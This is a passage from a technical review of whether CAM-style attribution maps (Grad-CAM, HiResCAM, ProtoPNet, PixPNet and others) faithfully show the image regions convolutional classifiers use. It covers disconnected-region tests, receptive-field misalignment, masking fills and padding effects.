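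The positive value comes from the final ReLU. Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is an average of linear weights, half of them zero and the rest random, so it is almost never exactly zero. For fixed filters, the weighted sum of activations at a cell follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average. In any one random network, a disconnected cell with some activation has an even chance of being highlighted. The theorem implies only that Grad-CAM does not distinguish disconnected cells from connected ones, not that it favors them. The condition $V>20$ matters only for the simplified bound, since the exact expression earlier in the proof is positive for any number of filters.

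The expected value is also proportional to $\lVert m\rVert_2$. Pixel values in the theorem range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a white patch gets twice as much attribution on average as a mid-grey one. In such a network, a bright sky would tend to stand out before any training, even if the linear layer did not use it.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau justify studying random weights by citing work in which, under certain conditions, networks stay close to their initial weights during training. In their 2025 summary, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, they still name the focus on untrained networks as the main limitation of the analysis.

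### A trained network that cannot use the bottom of the image

For their experiment with a trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max pool from VGG-16, so that the head receives feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. They set the weights between the lower nine rows of cells and the first dense layer to zero and kept them at zero while training the network on ImageNet, so only the upper five rows can affect the score.

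The disconnected part of the image is smaller than nine fourteenths because the connected cells have wide receptive fields. In VGG-16, the recursion puts the last pixel row of a cell's field at $16i+105$, where $i$ is the cell's row, counting from 0. For the lowest connected row of cells, $i=4$, that is pixel row 169. The score can therefore depend on the top 170 rows of pixels but not on the remaining 54, which make up 24% of the image. The study finds the same 54 rows by tracing the mask back through the layers.

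The masked network still works as a classifier. It classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop is small because objects in ImageNet photographs are centred.

They made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Each image has one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the disconnected band. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another. These composites have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make photographs of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly inside the band.

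For an enlarged map $\Lambda$, the measure of error is

$$
\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{band}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2},
$$

where each norm is the square root of a sum of squares. The results below are averages of $100\,\mu$ over the images, and a correct map would score 0.

| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
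| Grad-CAM++ | Mean of the positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient, adjusted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the class score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
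| EigenCAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A uniform map, with the same value everywhere, is a useful baseline for these scores. The band contains 54 of the 224 rows, so a uniform map would score $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49. Grad-CAM scores well below that. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its sum of squares in the band, compared with 24% for a uniform map. EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map. The scores also vary a lot between images, with a spread of 13.4 around Grad-CAM's average on STACK-MIX.

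Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they make about the same error as Grad-CAM. This fits the two-cell example, where the error comes from using one weight per feature map, not from how a method calculates that weight.

Enlarging the map cannot explain the error either. The lowest connected cells appear over pixel rows 64 to 79, and six rows of disconnected cells separate them from the cells displayed over most of the band. Smoothing between neighbouring cells cannot spread attribution that far, so the highlights in the band must come from cells that the head does not use.

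A cell in row 11 may have responded to the upper animal as well as the lower one, because its receptive field begins at pixel row 86. The highlight is wrong in either case, because the head ignores the cell and the pixels displayed under it cannot affect the score.

The test images also make the error likely. The second animal belongs to the same class as the first, so it tends to activate the feature maps that Grad-CAM weights most heavily. Grass or sky in the band might activate those maps less and produce a lower score. Neither image set includes that comparison, so the figure of 22.7 may not be typical of everyday photographs.

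### Blank areas that the network does use

HiResCAM scores 0.0 because the mask makes the gradient zero in the lower nine rows of cells, which leaves those cells blank on the map. But they cover far more of the image than the disconnected band does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 136 rows of pixels, or 61% of the image.

The score depends on 82 of those rows. The lowest connected cells are centred at pixel row 71.5, and interpolation fades their values to zero by the next row of centres, at 87.5, but their receptive fields extend down to row 169. An animal's paw at row 100 could therefore raise the score through one of these cells, but HiResCAM would show the contribution higher up and leave the paw blank.

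If the standard deviation of VGG-16's effective receptive field is roughly 26 pixels, about a quarter of the weight for the lowest connected cells falls on pixels below row 87, where the map is blank. Almost none of it falls near row 169. HiResCAM correctly identifies the cells that contributed, but pixels under a blank patch of the enlarged map may still have influenced the output.

### Four photographs in a grid

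Rao and colleagues used disconnected regions to compare a wider range of methods. They arranged photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and explained the score for the class of one of them. The result is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph:

$$
L=\frac{\text{positive attribution inside the correct photograph}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}} .
$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, with 2,000 maps per method for each of its three versions.

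In the existing version, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), the network processes the whole grid, so all four photographs can affect every score. Each photograph shows a different class, but two of the classes may be dog breeds. The second dog may then raise the score for the first dog's breed, so a highlight on the second dog need not be an error.

DiFull removes this doubt because the network processes each photograph separately through its convolutional layers and has a separate head for each one. The score for the top left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three. Processing them separately also changes the padding, since each photograph has zeros along the inner edges of the grid where a neighbour would otherwise be.

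DiPart is a compromise in which the convolutional layers process the grid as one image, but each head uses only the cells over its own photograph. Those cells can still respond to neighbouring photographs that lie within their receptive fields.

In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one. A method that only finds objects of that class will highlight both, even though the head for the top left photograph has no connection to the bottom right one.

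Rao and colleagues tested VGG-19, ResNet-152 and five other convolutional networks. They computed maps at several depths, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the head while gradient maps go all the way back to the pixels. The main patterns were:

| Method | GridPG | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Poor at the input, good at the last convolutional layer | Near-perfect at every layer |
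| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Good at every layer with well-chosen settings | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor until close to the last convolutional layer, then good | Poor at the input; at the last layer, highlights both photographs of the repeated class |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers | Good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

The gradient methods do well on DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. When Rao and colleagues applied the same methods to the input in GridPG, the wrong photographs received nearly as much positive attribution as the right one. A near-perfect result on DiFull is therefore a minimum requirement, and it does not show whether the attribution within the correct photograph is in the right place. The plain gradient also meets this requirement, even though its maps are noisy and biased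 towards the centre.

Grad-CAM fails on the repeated class because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. Only the top left quarter has non-zero gradients, so the overall average is a quarter of the average there, but Grad-CAM applies it everywhere, including where the gradient is zero. Two photographs that activated the feature maps equally would therefore appear equally bright, and if nothing else were highlighted, Grad-CAM would score 0.5. Layer-CAM avoids this error by keeping a separate gradient for each cell.

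Occlusion covers one small patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. Covering part of a disconnected region does not change the score, so that part gets no attribution unless the covered patch also overlaps the correct photograph. At later layers the patch is larger relative to the feature map, and such overlaps account for more of the result.

RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and gives each pixel credit according to the network's scores while that pixel was visible. A disconnected pixel is often visible at the same time as useful ones, so it gets credit for their effect. The maps also remained noisy with 1,000 random masks.

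Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, according to their contributions. It did best overall, but Rao and colleagues made one version of it fail by adding a layer in which one unit sums the activations from the disconnected photographs and another holds the negative of that sum. The two units cancel, so the scores do not change, but this version of LRP divides the score only among positive contributions. If the connected region contributes 2 and the added units contribute 3 and −3, the score is 2, and LRP assigns 0.8 of it to the connected region and 1.2 to the disconnected photographs. The example proves that two networks with identical scores for every image can get very different maps from this method, although an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a layer.

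DiPart gave results similar to those of DiFull, with a small difference from overlapping receptive fields. At the input of VGG-19, the gradient methods also highlighted a thin strip of the neighbouring photographs. By the receptive-field recursion, a cell beside the boundary in VGG-19 can depend on pixels up to 118 columns into the next photograph, more than half its width. The visible strip is much thinner because the outer part of the field has little effect.

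For ResNet-152, DiPart does not strictly disconnect anything, because the theoretical receptive field is 1,451 pixels wide and the grid is only 448. Every cell could in principle depend on all four photographs. The similar results suggest that distant pixels have little influence in practice, but DiPart cannot provide ground truth as DiFull does, since a faint highlight on a neighbouring photograph may be correct.

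### Incorrect maps that people prefer

Without a disconnected region, this kind of error is hard to notice because Grad-CAM's maps often fit the object better than accurate maps do. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object. They replaced the pooling at the end of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with an extra convolution and a single fully connected layer. With final layers of this type, HiResCAM's values add up to exactly the score minus the bias.

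The reported distance from the reference, the locations the network used, is zero for HiResCAM in every class and ranges from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because its map and the reference are both defined as weight times activation. The useful result is that Grad-CAM's maps differ from the reference in all 20 classes.

When Draelos and Carin measured how well the maps matched the outlines of the objects, Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM. The average overlap was 31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet variant. They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet variant without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53% of the answers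 and HiResCAM in 26%.

Draelos and Carin conclude that explanations should not be judged by their overlap with the object. If a network recognises boats partly by the water, an accurate map should include the water, and its overlap with the boat will be low. A highlight on the background may therefore be accurate even if it looks like a mistake by the method.

Grad-CAM can also err by highlighting regions outside the object. In chest scans, its maps for two lung abnormalities highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM's maps for the same network highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

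### Which networks are exposed

The error depends on gradients that differ between the cells of a feature map. If a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradients within each feature map are equal, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same attribution map. Draelos and Carin prove this and list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks it covers. They had to change the heads of their own test networks to make the two methods differ.

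Rao and colleagues' experiments provide direct evidence of the equal gradients. In every network except the two VGGs, the plain gradient's localisation score at the last convolutional layer was the same for all images, because pooling gives every cell an equal share of the gradient.

Some of these results have limited relevance to ordinary networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a ResNet pools each feature map before the linear layer, so that layer cannot use the upper half of the map and ignore the lower half. DiFull does produce the error in ResNet-152, where Grad-CAM highlights the repeated photograph, but only because DiFull's modified heads pool over one quarter of the grid. An unmodified ResNet would not have this problem at its last layer.

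*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) describes a head with no learned weights. It assigns a group of feature maps to each class and uses the group's average as the class's score. The gradient of that score is the same positive constant for every cell in the group and zero for all other feature maps. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the average of the class's feature maps, multiplied by a constant. Using one weight per feature map does no harm here, because the head treats all positions alike.

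The main designs compare as follows, for maps computed at the last convolutional layer:

| Head | Gradients within a feature map | Can Grad-CAM credit a disconnected cell? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer (ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet) | Equal | No |
| Global average pooling, then several dense layers | Equal | No |
| Flattening, then one linear layer | Different | Yes |
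| Flattening, then several dense layers (VGG) | Different | Yes |

At earlier layers, gradients differ between cells whichever head the network uses, because later convolutions and ReLUs treat positions differently. Computing Grad-CAM at these layers to get a finer map therefore brings back the averaging problem, even in a ResNet. This may contribute to Grad-CAM's poor results at early layers in GridPG, where its maps tended to highlight edges in all four photographs regardless of class.

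When the head has several dense layers, HiResCAM always gives zero to a disconnected cell, as the masked VGG shows, but it can also give zero to a cell that matters. Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and the only cell holds $a=3$. The score is 3 − 2 = 1, and it would fall to 0 if the cell's value were 0. But the gradient at $a=3$ is 1 − 1 = 0, so HiResCAM gives the cell zero attribution. Draelos and Carin therefore claim no guarantee for such heads or for earlier layers. For sensitive uses, they recommend the original CAM with a pooling head, or HiResCAM with a single fully connected layer.

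How large the error is in an ordinary VGG remains unclear. Its dense layers could learn to give little weight to features from the corners or the bottom of the image, particularly if objects rarely appear there. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about networks that learn to rely on one fixed part of the image. But regions with small weights can still influence the output, so without a mask there is no region where any attribution must be wrong. The masked VGG shows that the error persists after training, but its size in the unmasked network would depend on how unevenly the dense layers had learned to use the feature maps.

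A VGG user who wants a broad highlight without this error can blur integrated-gradients maps with a Gaussian. Rao and colleagues found that the blurred maps localised objects about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, a blur with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels raised the rank correlation between the localisation scores of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78. The blur spreads some attribution across the edges of a disconnected region, but it cannot create a highlight deep inside one.

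For the springer spaniel in the corner of a lawn, the type of head determines whether cells over the grass could be bright without affecting the score. If the network is an ordinary ResNet and the map comes from its last convolutional layer, those cells did raise the score, though they may have been responding to the dog.

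## Altering the image: does the highlighted patch hold the evidence?

Researchers can check which pixels a bright cell responded to by changing the image inside or outside its displayed patch and recomputing the cell's value.

### A dog above the highlighted grass

Enlarging a map places each cell's value by its position in the grid alone. In VGG-16, a 14 × 14 grid covers a 224 × 224 image, with cells 16 pixels apart. Suppose every cell holds 0 except the one in row 12, column 3 (counting from 0), which holds 1. Its centre is at pixel row 7.5 + 16 × 12 = 199.5 and pixel column 7.5 + 16 × 3 = 55.5. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge the map, puts the highest value there, and the values fall to zero 16 pixels away in each direction. This produces a small blob near the bottom left of the image.

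The cell's theoretical receptive field is much larger than the displayed patch. Within the image, it covers rows 102 to 223 and columns 0 to 153, which is 37% of the picture. The patch makes up about 1.4% of that area. If there is grass at row 200 and a dog between rows 110 and 180, the dog can cause the highlight on the grass. By the earlier rough estimate for VGG-16, only about an eighth of the cell's weight lies more than 30 rows above its centre, but a strong response to the dog's legs could still outweigh a weak response to the grass.

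Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) called the problem "receptive field misalignment" in *On the receptive field misalignment in CAM-based visual explanations*. As an extreme example, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that swapping the rows and columns of a feature map would break the link between a cell's position in the grid and the image region beneath it. In a network with global average pooling, the class score would stay the same, but a highlighted patch at the bottom left of the heatmap would move to the top right.

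Two changes to the photograph would help to identify what the cell responded to:

| Change | If the cell responded to the grass | If the cell responded to the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the grass under the blob | Its value falls | Its value hardly changes |
| Replace the dog and keep the grass | Its value hardly changes | Its value falls |

The value may fall in both tests if the cell combines the two. Measuring the cell itself as well as the class score is important because the grass could affect the score through other cells.

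### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Prototype networks are convenient for this kind of test because each part of their explanation comes from comparing individual cells with a stored example. At each position, the last convolutional layer produces a list of numbers $z$. The network compares $z$ with learned lists called prototypes, one of which might represent a blue jay's head. ProtoPNet, the original design, calculates the similarity as

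$$
\mathrm{sim}(p,z)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert_2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert_2+\eta},
$$

where $p$ is the prototype and $\eta$ is a very small number. It takes each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image and combines these values into class scores. To explain a prediction, it enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the highest values. The user is meant to see which part of the bird resembles the prototype.

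Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the similarity really depends on the pixels in the box. They define spatial misalignment as

$$
\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\ \lVert \mathrm{sim}(p,f(x))-\mathrm{sim}(p,f(\bar x))\rVert ,
$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature map for the image $x$, and $\bar x$ can be any image that differs from $x$ only outside the highlighted region. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside that region can affect the similarities.

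It is impossible to try every $\bar x$, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, a collection covering 200 bird species, Sacha and colleagues took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then followed the gradient to lower that similarity, changing only pixels outside the box. The search took 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, with a limit of 0.4 on the total change, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The protected area is also large. A compact region with 10% of a 224 × 224 image is about 71 pixels wide, much larger than one displayed patch.

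The benchmark measures three effects. Location change compares the box before the attack, $b$, with the new box, $\bar b$:

$$
\mathrm{PLC}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|b\cap\bar b|}{|b\cup\bar b|}\right].
$$

Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity, $g$:

$$
\mathrm{PAC}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)}\right].
$$

Rank change is the average increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the chosen one. Sacha and colleagues also recorded classification accuracy before and after the attack. They tested ProtoPNet and three successors: TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting $z$ onto the prototype, ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree, which arranges them in a decision tree. The results without any added protection were:

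| Design | Convolutional network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-34 | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 71.0, 64.9 |
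| TesNet | VGG-16 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 79.3, 72.6 |

In every design, pixels outside the box could change both the box's location and the similarity inside it. The shifts in location were moderate, since a change of 24% corresponds to sliding a box sideways by about 14% of its width. ProtoPNet and TesNet were also vulnerable on photographs of cars, where activation fell by 28.4% in ProtoPNet and 1.8% in TesNet.

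The falls in accuracy are weaker evidence of misplaced explanations, because most of the bird may lie outside the box and a classifier can reasonably use those parts. The rank changes are also hard to compare between designs. ProtoPNet usually has about 2,000 prototypes for these birds and ProtoTree about 200, so a fall of 13 places is much more serious in ProtoTree.

Sacha and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 did better than ResNet-34 because its receptive field is narrower. That is plausible, since ResNet-34's theoretical field is more than four times as wide. But the networks also differ in depth and skip connections, and VGG-16 did not do better on every measure. TesNet lost more accuracy with VGG-16 (6.7 percentage points) than with ResNet-34 (5.8).

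The receptive field also cannot explain why ProtoPNet's activation fell by 23.7% and TesNet's by only 3.4%, since both used the same ResNet-34. Removing the special terms from TesNet's training objective did not make it less robust, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function makes it more robust. ProtoPNet's formula is very sensitive when a cell nearly matches a prototype. If the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity falls by 25%, from 2.40 to 1.79. Part of the difference between the designs may therefore come from how they convert distances into similarities rather than from how much of the image each cell uses.

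The attack also measures the largest effect it can find from outside pixels, not their usual effect. Suppose a cell's value depends on 10,000 outside pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the cell's value reduces it by 1. If the directions are random, the typical change is only about 0.01. The benchmark proves that pixels outside the box can affect the similarity, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary grass or sky there has caused a highlight.

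### Drawing the whole receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues change the heatmap so that it covers all the pixels a cell can use. Their prototype network, PixPNet, assigns each cell's similarity score to every pixel in the cell's theoretical receptive field. Where fields overlap, the pixel keeps the highest value.

For example, three cells could have similarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, with fields covering pixels 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. Giving each pixel the highest similarity among the cells that cover it produces the map 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4. Ordinary enlargement would put the peak at pixel 3 alone, although the evidence might be at pixel 2 or 4. Taking the maximum suits a prototype network, which uses only the highest similarity for each prototype.

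With this mapping, the single bright cell in the VGG-16 example would colour more than a third of the image. The map would correctly show which pixels could have contributed, but it would not help much in finding the ones that did. In most earlier prototype networks, every cell's receptive field covers the entire image, so maps based on receptive fields would be uniform.

PixPNet therefore uses shallower networks, or stops before the final layers, to keep the fields small. Carmichael and colleagues measure field size as the average share of the image that a cell's field covers. For VGG-16 after its last max pool, this average is 52.5%, which matches the value given by the receptive-field recursion. They trained several versions on the bird photographs without cropping them to the birds.

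To compare the two kinds of map, they started with a random image and put the real pixels back in the order of their attribution. A better map should restore the original similarity sooner. The last two columns give the percentage of pixels this took:

| Network and last layer used | Average field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, field-based map (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged map (%) |
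|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pool | 8.3 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 30.5 |
| VGG-13, fourth pool | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, fourth pool | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-19, fourth pool | 22.8 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| VGG-13, fifth pool | 33.5 | 78.1 | 29.5 | 99.2 |
| VGG-16, fifth pool | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, fifth pool | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

Accuracy rises with receptive field size, but the gain becomes small. Enlarging the field from 9.7% to 52.5% of the image adds 4.5 percentage points, and enlarging it further to 70.4% adds only 0.3. Some of this gain may come from depth, since the networks with larger fields also have more layers. Field size alone does not determine accuracy. A shortened ResNet-18 with an average field of 15.4% reached only 57.2% accuracy, far below the VGG-16 version with a similar field.

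The restoration test favours field-based maps by design, because the strongest cell's similarity should return to its original value once the cell's whole field is restored, whatever the rest of the image contains. Even so, the enlarged maps did surprisingly badly. With VGG-19 cut at the fourth pool, the average field covers less than a quarter of the image, but the original similarity returned only after 99.9% of the pixels were restored. The enlarged map's highest-ranked pixels clearly did not include all the pixels the cell needed.

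### Misplaced highlights in ordinary classifiers

Recent studies have looked for the same problem in classifiers without prototypes. *FAME* examines individual cells in the final 7 × 7 feature map of a ResNet-101. It changes the image step by step to push one cell's activations towards zero, then maps how much each pixel changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a local part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the surrounding background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the feature map depended on the middle of the face.

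These are selected pictures, and the method optimises its changes, so it also shows possible influence. *FAME* adds a broader test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. It removes the pixels with the highest attribution and measures the damage to the classifier with a score called ROAD, where a higher value means more damage. Removing the top 10% gave 0.43 for FAME's own maps and 0.27 for Grad-CAM, so the pixels Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly were not the ones the network needed most. Grad-CAM could be placing attribution in the wrong areas, or its maps could simply be too coarse to pick out small details. When the test removed half the pixels, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, with 2.26 against 2.17.

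In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained classifiers to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers in 64 × 64 pixel images. In the examples they display, Grad-CAM for a ResNet-18 with added attention modules highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left corner for all nine classes. For a DenseNet-121, the patch was usually at the lower left or lower right. The average rank correlation between the heatmaps and the actual defects was 0.04 for the ResNet and 0.02 for the DenseNet, although both classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 90%.

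For one wafer with a defect in the middle, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left. But an occlusion map highlighted the middle, so the network was sensitive to the defect.

The size of the feature maps may be part of the reason. In their standard form, both networks reduce a 64 × 64 image to 2 × 2 cells. Each cell's displayed patch is a quarter of the image, but its receptive field can include the whole wafer, so any of the four cells could respond to a central defect. Uneven padding might also help explain why the ResNet's blobs tended to appear in the upper left, because the network does not use the padding evenly on 64 × 64 images. Jia and colleagues did not test this, and the DenseNet's blobs were at the bottom.

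*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a detector for the concept "building", trained on a network's internal features. A map of the image regions that supported the detection strongly highlighted the sky in the upper left corner. The study suggests that padding gave the network information about position. The detector may instead have responded to sky, but then the rest of the sky should also have been highlighted. Replacing the sky in that corner, or moving the picture, would help distinguish the two explanations.

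A sharper map may not solve the problem. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, warns that some newer methods refine their maps with a separate segmentation model, so the result partly reflects where that model locates objects. A blurry highlight beside a dog might then become a neat outline of the dog, or of a patch of grass, without providing better evidence of what the classifier used.

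### Moving the object

If a highlight depends on the dog, it should move when the dog moves. A highlight that stays in the same place may depend on the background or the architecture. It is best to move only the dog, since shifting the whole photograph also moves the grass. Small shifts can also be misleading because the cells in VGG-16 are 16 pixels apart. Moving an object by 5 pixels changes how strongly the neighbouring cells respond but cannot move the pattern by exactly one cell.

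In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, Szabó and Horváth (2023) measured how such shifts change gradient maps. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and classify handwritten digits placed on ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks only on digits in the central 30% of the image's width and height, and others only on digits near the edges. They then moved each digit and its background together and compared the new gradient map with the one for the centred digit.

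In the networks trained on central digits, the maps changed greatly when the digit came close to the border, even though it stayed fully inside the image. This large change did not occur in the networks trained on digits near the edges, and it disappeared in the centrally trained networks when they used circular padding. The change therefore came from an interaction between the padding and where the digits appeared in the training images, not just from the digit's new position.

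The predictions had changed as well. When the networks trained on central digits had to find digits near the edges, their average error (the loss used in training) rose from 0.0004 to 7.0. The networks trained on digits near the edges had an error of 0.0007 on central digits. A map that looks wrong when an object is near the border may accurately explain a wrong prediction.

Szabó and Horváth found the same weakness in standard classifiers. They shifted 100 ImageNet photographs until the object reached the border, wrapping pixels pushed off one side around to the other. For a picture of a junco, VGG-16's confidence in the correct class fell from 74% to 0.7%, and it classified the bird as an ostrich with 99% confidence. Accuracy on the shifted set was 7% for VGG-16 and 5% for ResNet-50, compared with more than 70% for each on the ordinary ImageNet test set.

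The wrapped pixels leave a visible seam, which is a possible confound. Szabó and Horváth point out that smaller shifts also created a seam but hardly affected the predictions. The seam is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although a large shift also moves it towards the middle of the picture and rearranges more of the background. Placing the same object at different positions on a complete background would be a safer way to test explanations.

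### What to put in the hole

If we cover the highlighted patch to see whether the score falls, the network may respond to the mask itself. Moving the object needs no mask but seems more complicated.

Masking a patch that holds no evidence can still change a network's score, because the mask can create evidence. For example, a small network might take a row of six grey pixels, each with the value 5. It subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest, so the score is 0. If a black mask sets the two middle pixels to 0, the row becomes 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 5, and the difference at the mask's right edge raises the score to 5. Filling those pixels with the row's original average would leave the score at 0.

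Blurring avoids hard edges but may leave enough information for the network to recognise the object, as *FAME* notes. The mask's shape may also reveal the object, since a grey mask that follows a dog's outline covers its fur and eyes but can still look like a dog.

These choices can change the results a lot. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 that classifies how photographs are composed. The researchers took the regions that people had marked as evidence for a class and altered the same regions in two ways. Blurring them lowered the class score by an average of 1.02, and 10% of predictions fell below the decision threshold. Filling them with the image's average colour lowered the score by an average of 2.03, and 21% of predictions fell below the threshold.

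Jia and colleagues found that the fill can even change which explanation looks best. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were:

| Network and type of map | Fill with zeros | Fill with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, map built from its attention weights | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
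| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The vision transformer's map ranked first of the four when the altered regions were filled with zeros, and third when they were blurred. Zero is a sensible fill for these wafers because it represents background. In a photograph it may create a black square, so the fill has to suit the data.

A method can also score better in the deletion test because of how it makes its map. RISE scored 0.09 on the wafer ResNet, much better than Grad-CAM's 0.49. But RISE covers pixels with zeros, as the test does, so its map is built to highlight the areas where zeros most disrupt the prediction. On photographs of manufactured objects, the result reversed, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.41 and RISE 0.89 on a ResNet of the same design, so neither method can serve as a universal reference for where the evidence is.

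A network may use a patch even if covering it with a suitable fill leaves the score unchanged. Suppose the score is the larger of the network's responses to a dog's left ear and right ear, and both responses are 3. Covering either ear alone leaves the score at 3, while covering both could reduce it to 0. Grass and a dog can provide redundant evidence in the same way. For the springer on the lawn, a careful test would cover the grass and the dog separately and together, try more than one fill, and put the same mask over an unhighlighted patch of lawn as a control.

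## Changing the padding or the architecture: what alters the maps

If padding or a wide receptive field causes a highlight, changing it should change the highlight. Researchers have changed the padding, the image size, the receptive fields, the training and the way they compute the attribution map. Most of these experiments measured accuracy or feature maps, and only some compared attribution maps.

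### Six ways to pad five pixels

Take a row of five pixels, a to e, and a kernel of three ones. The padding methods differ in what they put next to pixel a, and correspondingly next to pixel e. The path counts for the five pixels are:

| Padding | Value to the left of a | After one layer | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 13, 22, 25, 22, 13 |
| Reflect | b | 2, 4, 3, 4, 2 | 17, 34, 33, 34, 17 |
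| Partial convolution | None | 2.5, 3.5, 3, 3.5, 2.5 | 21.1, 31.1, 30.5, 31.1, 21.1 |
| Symmetric | a | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| Replicate | a | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| Circular | e | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 |

Partial convolution treats positions beyond the edge as missing and scales up the sum over the remaining positions, here by 3/2, so its counts are weighted.

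With symmetric padding, the first output cell is the sum of a, a and b, and the second is the sum of a, b and c. Pixel a therefore contributes three times. Pixel b also contributes three times, once to each of the first three cells. The same holds at the right end. Because all the counts are equal after one layer, each further layer multiplies them by 3.

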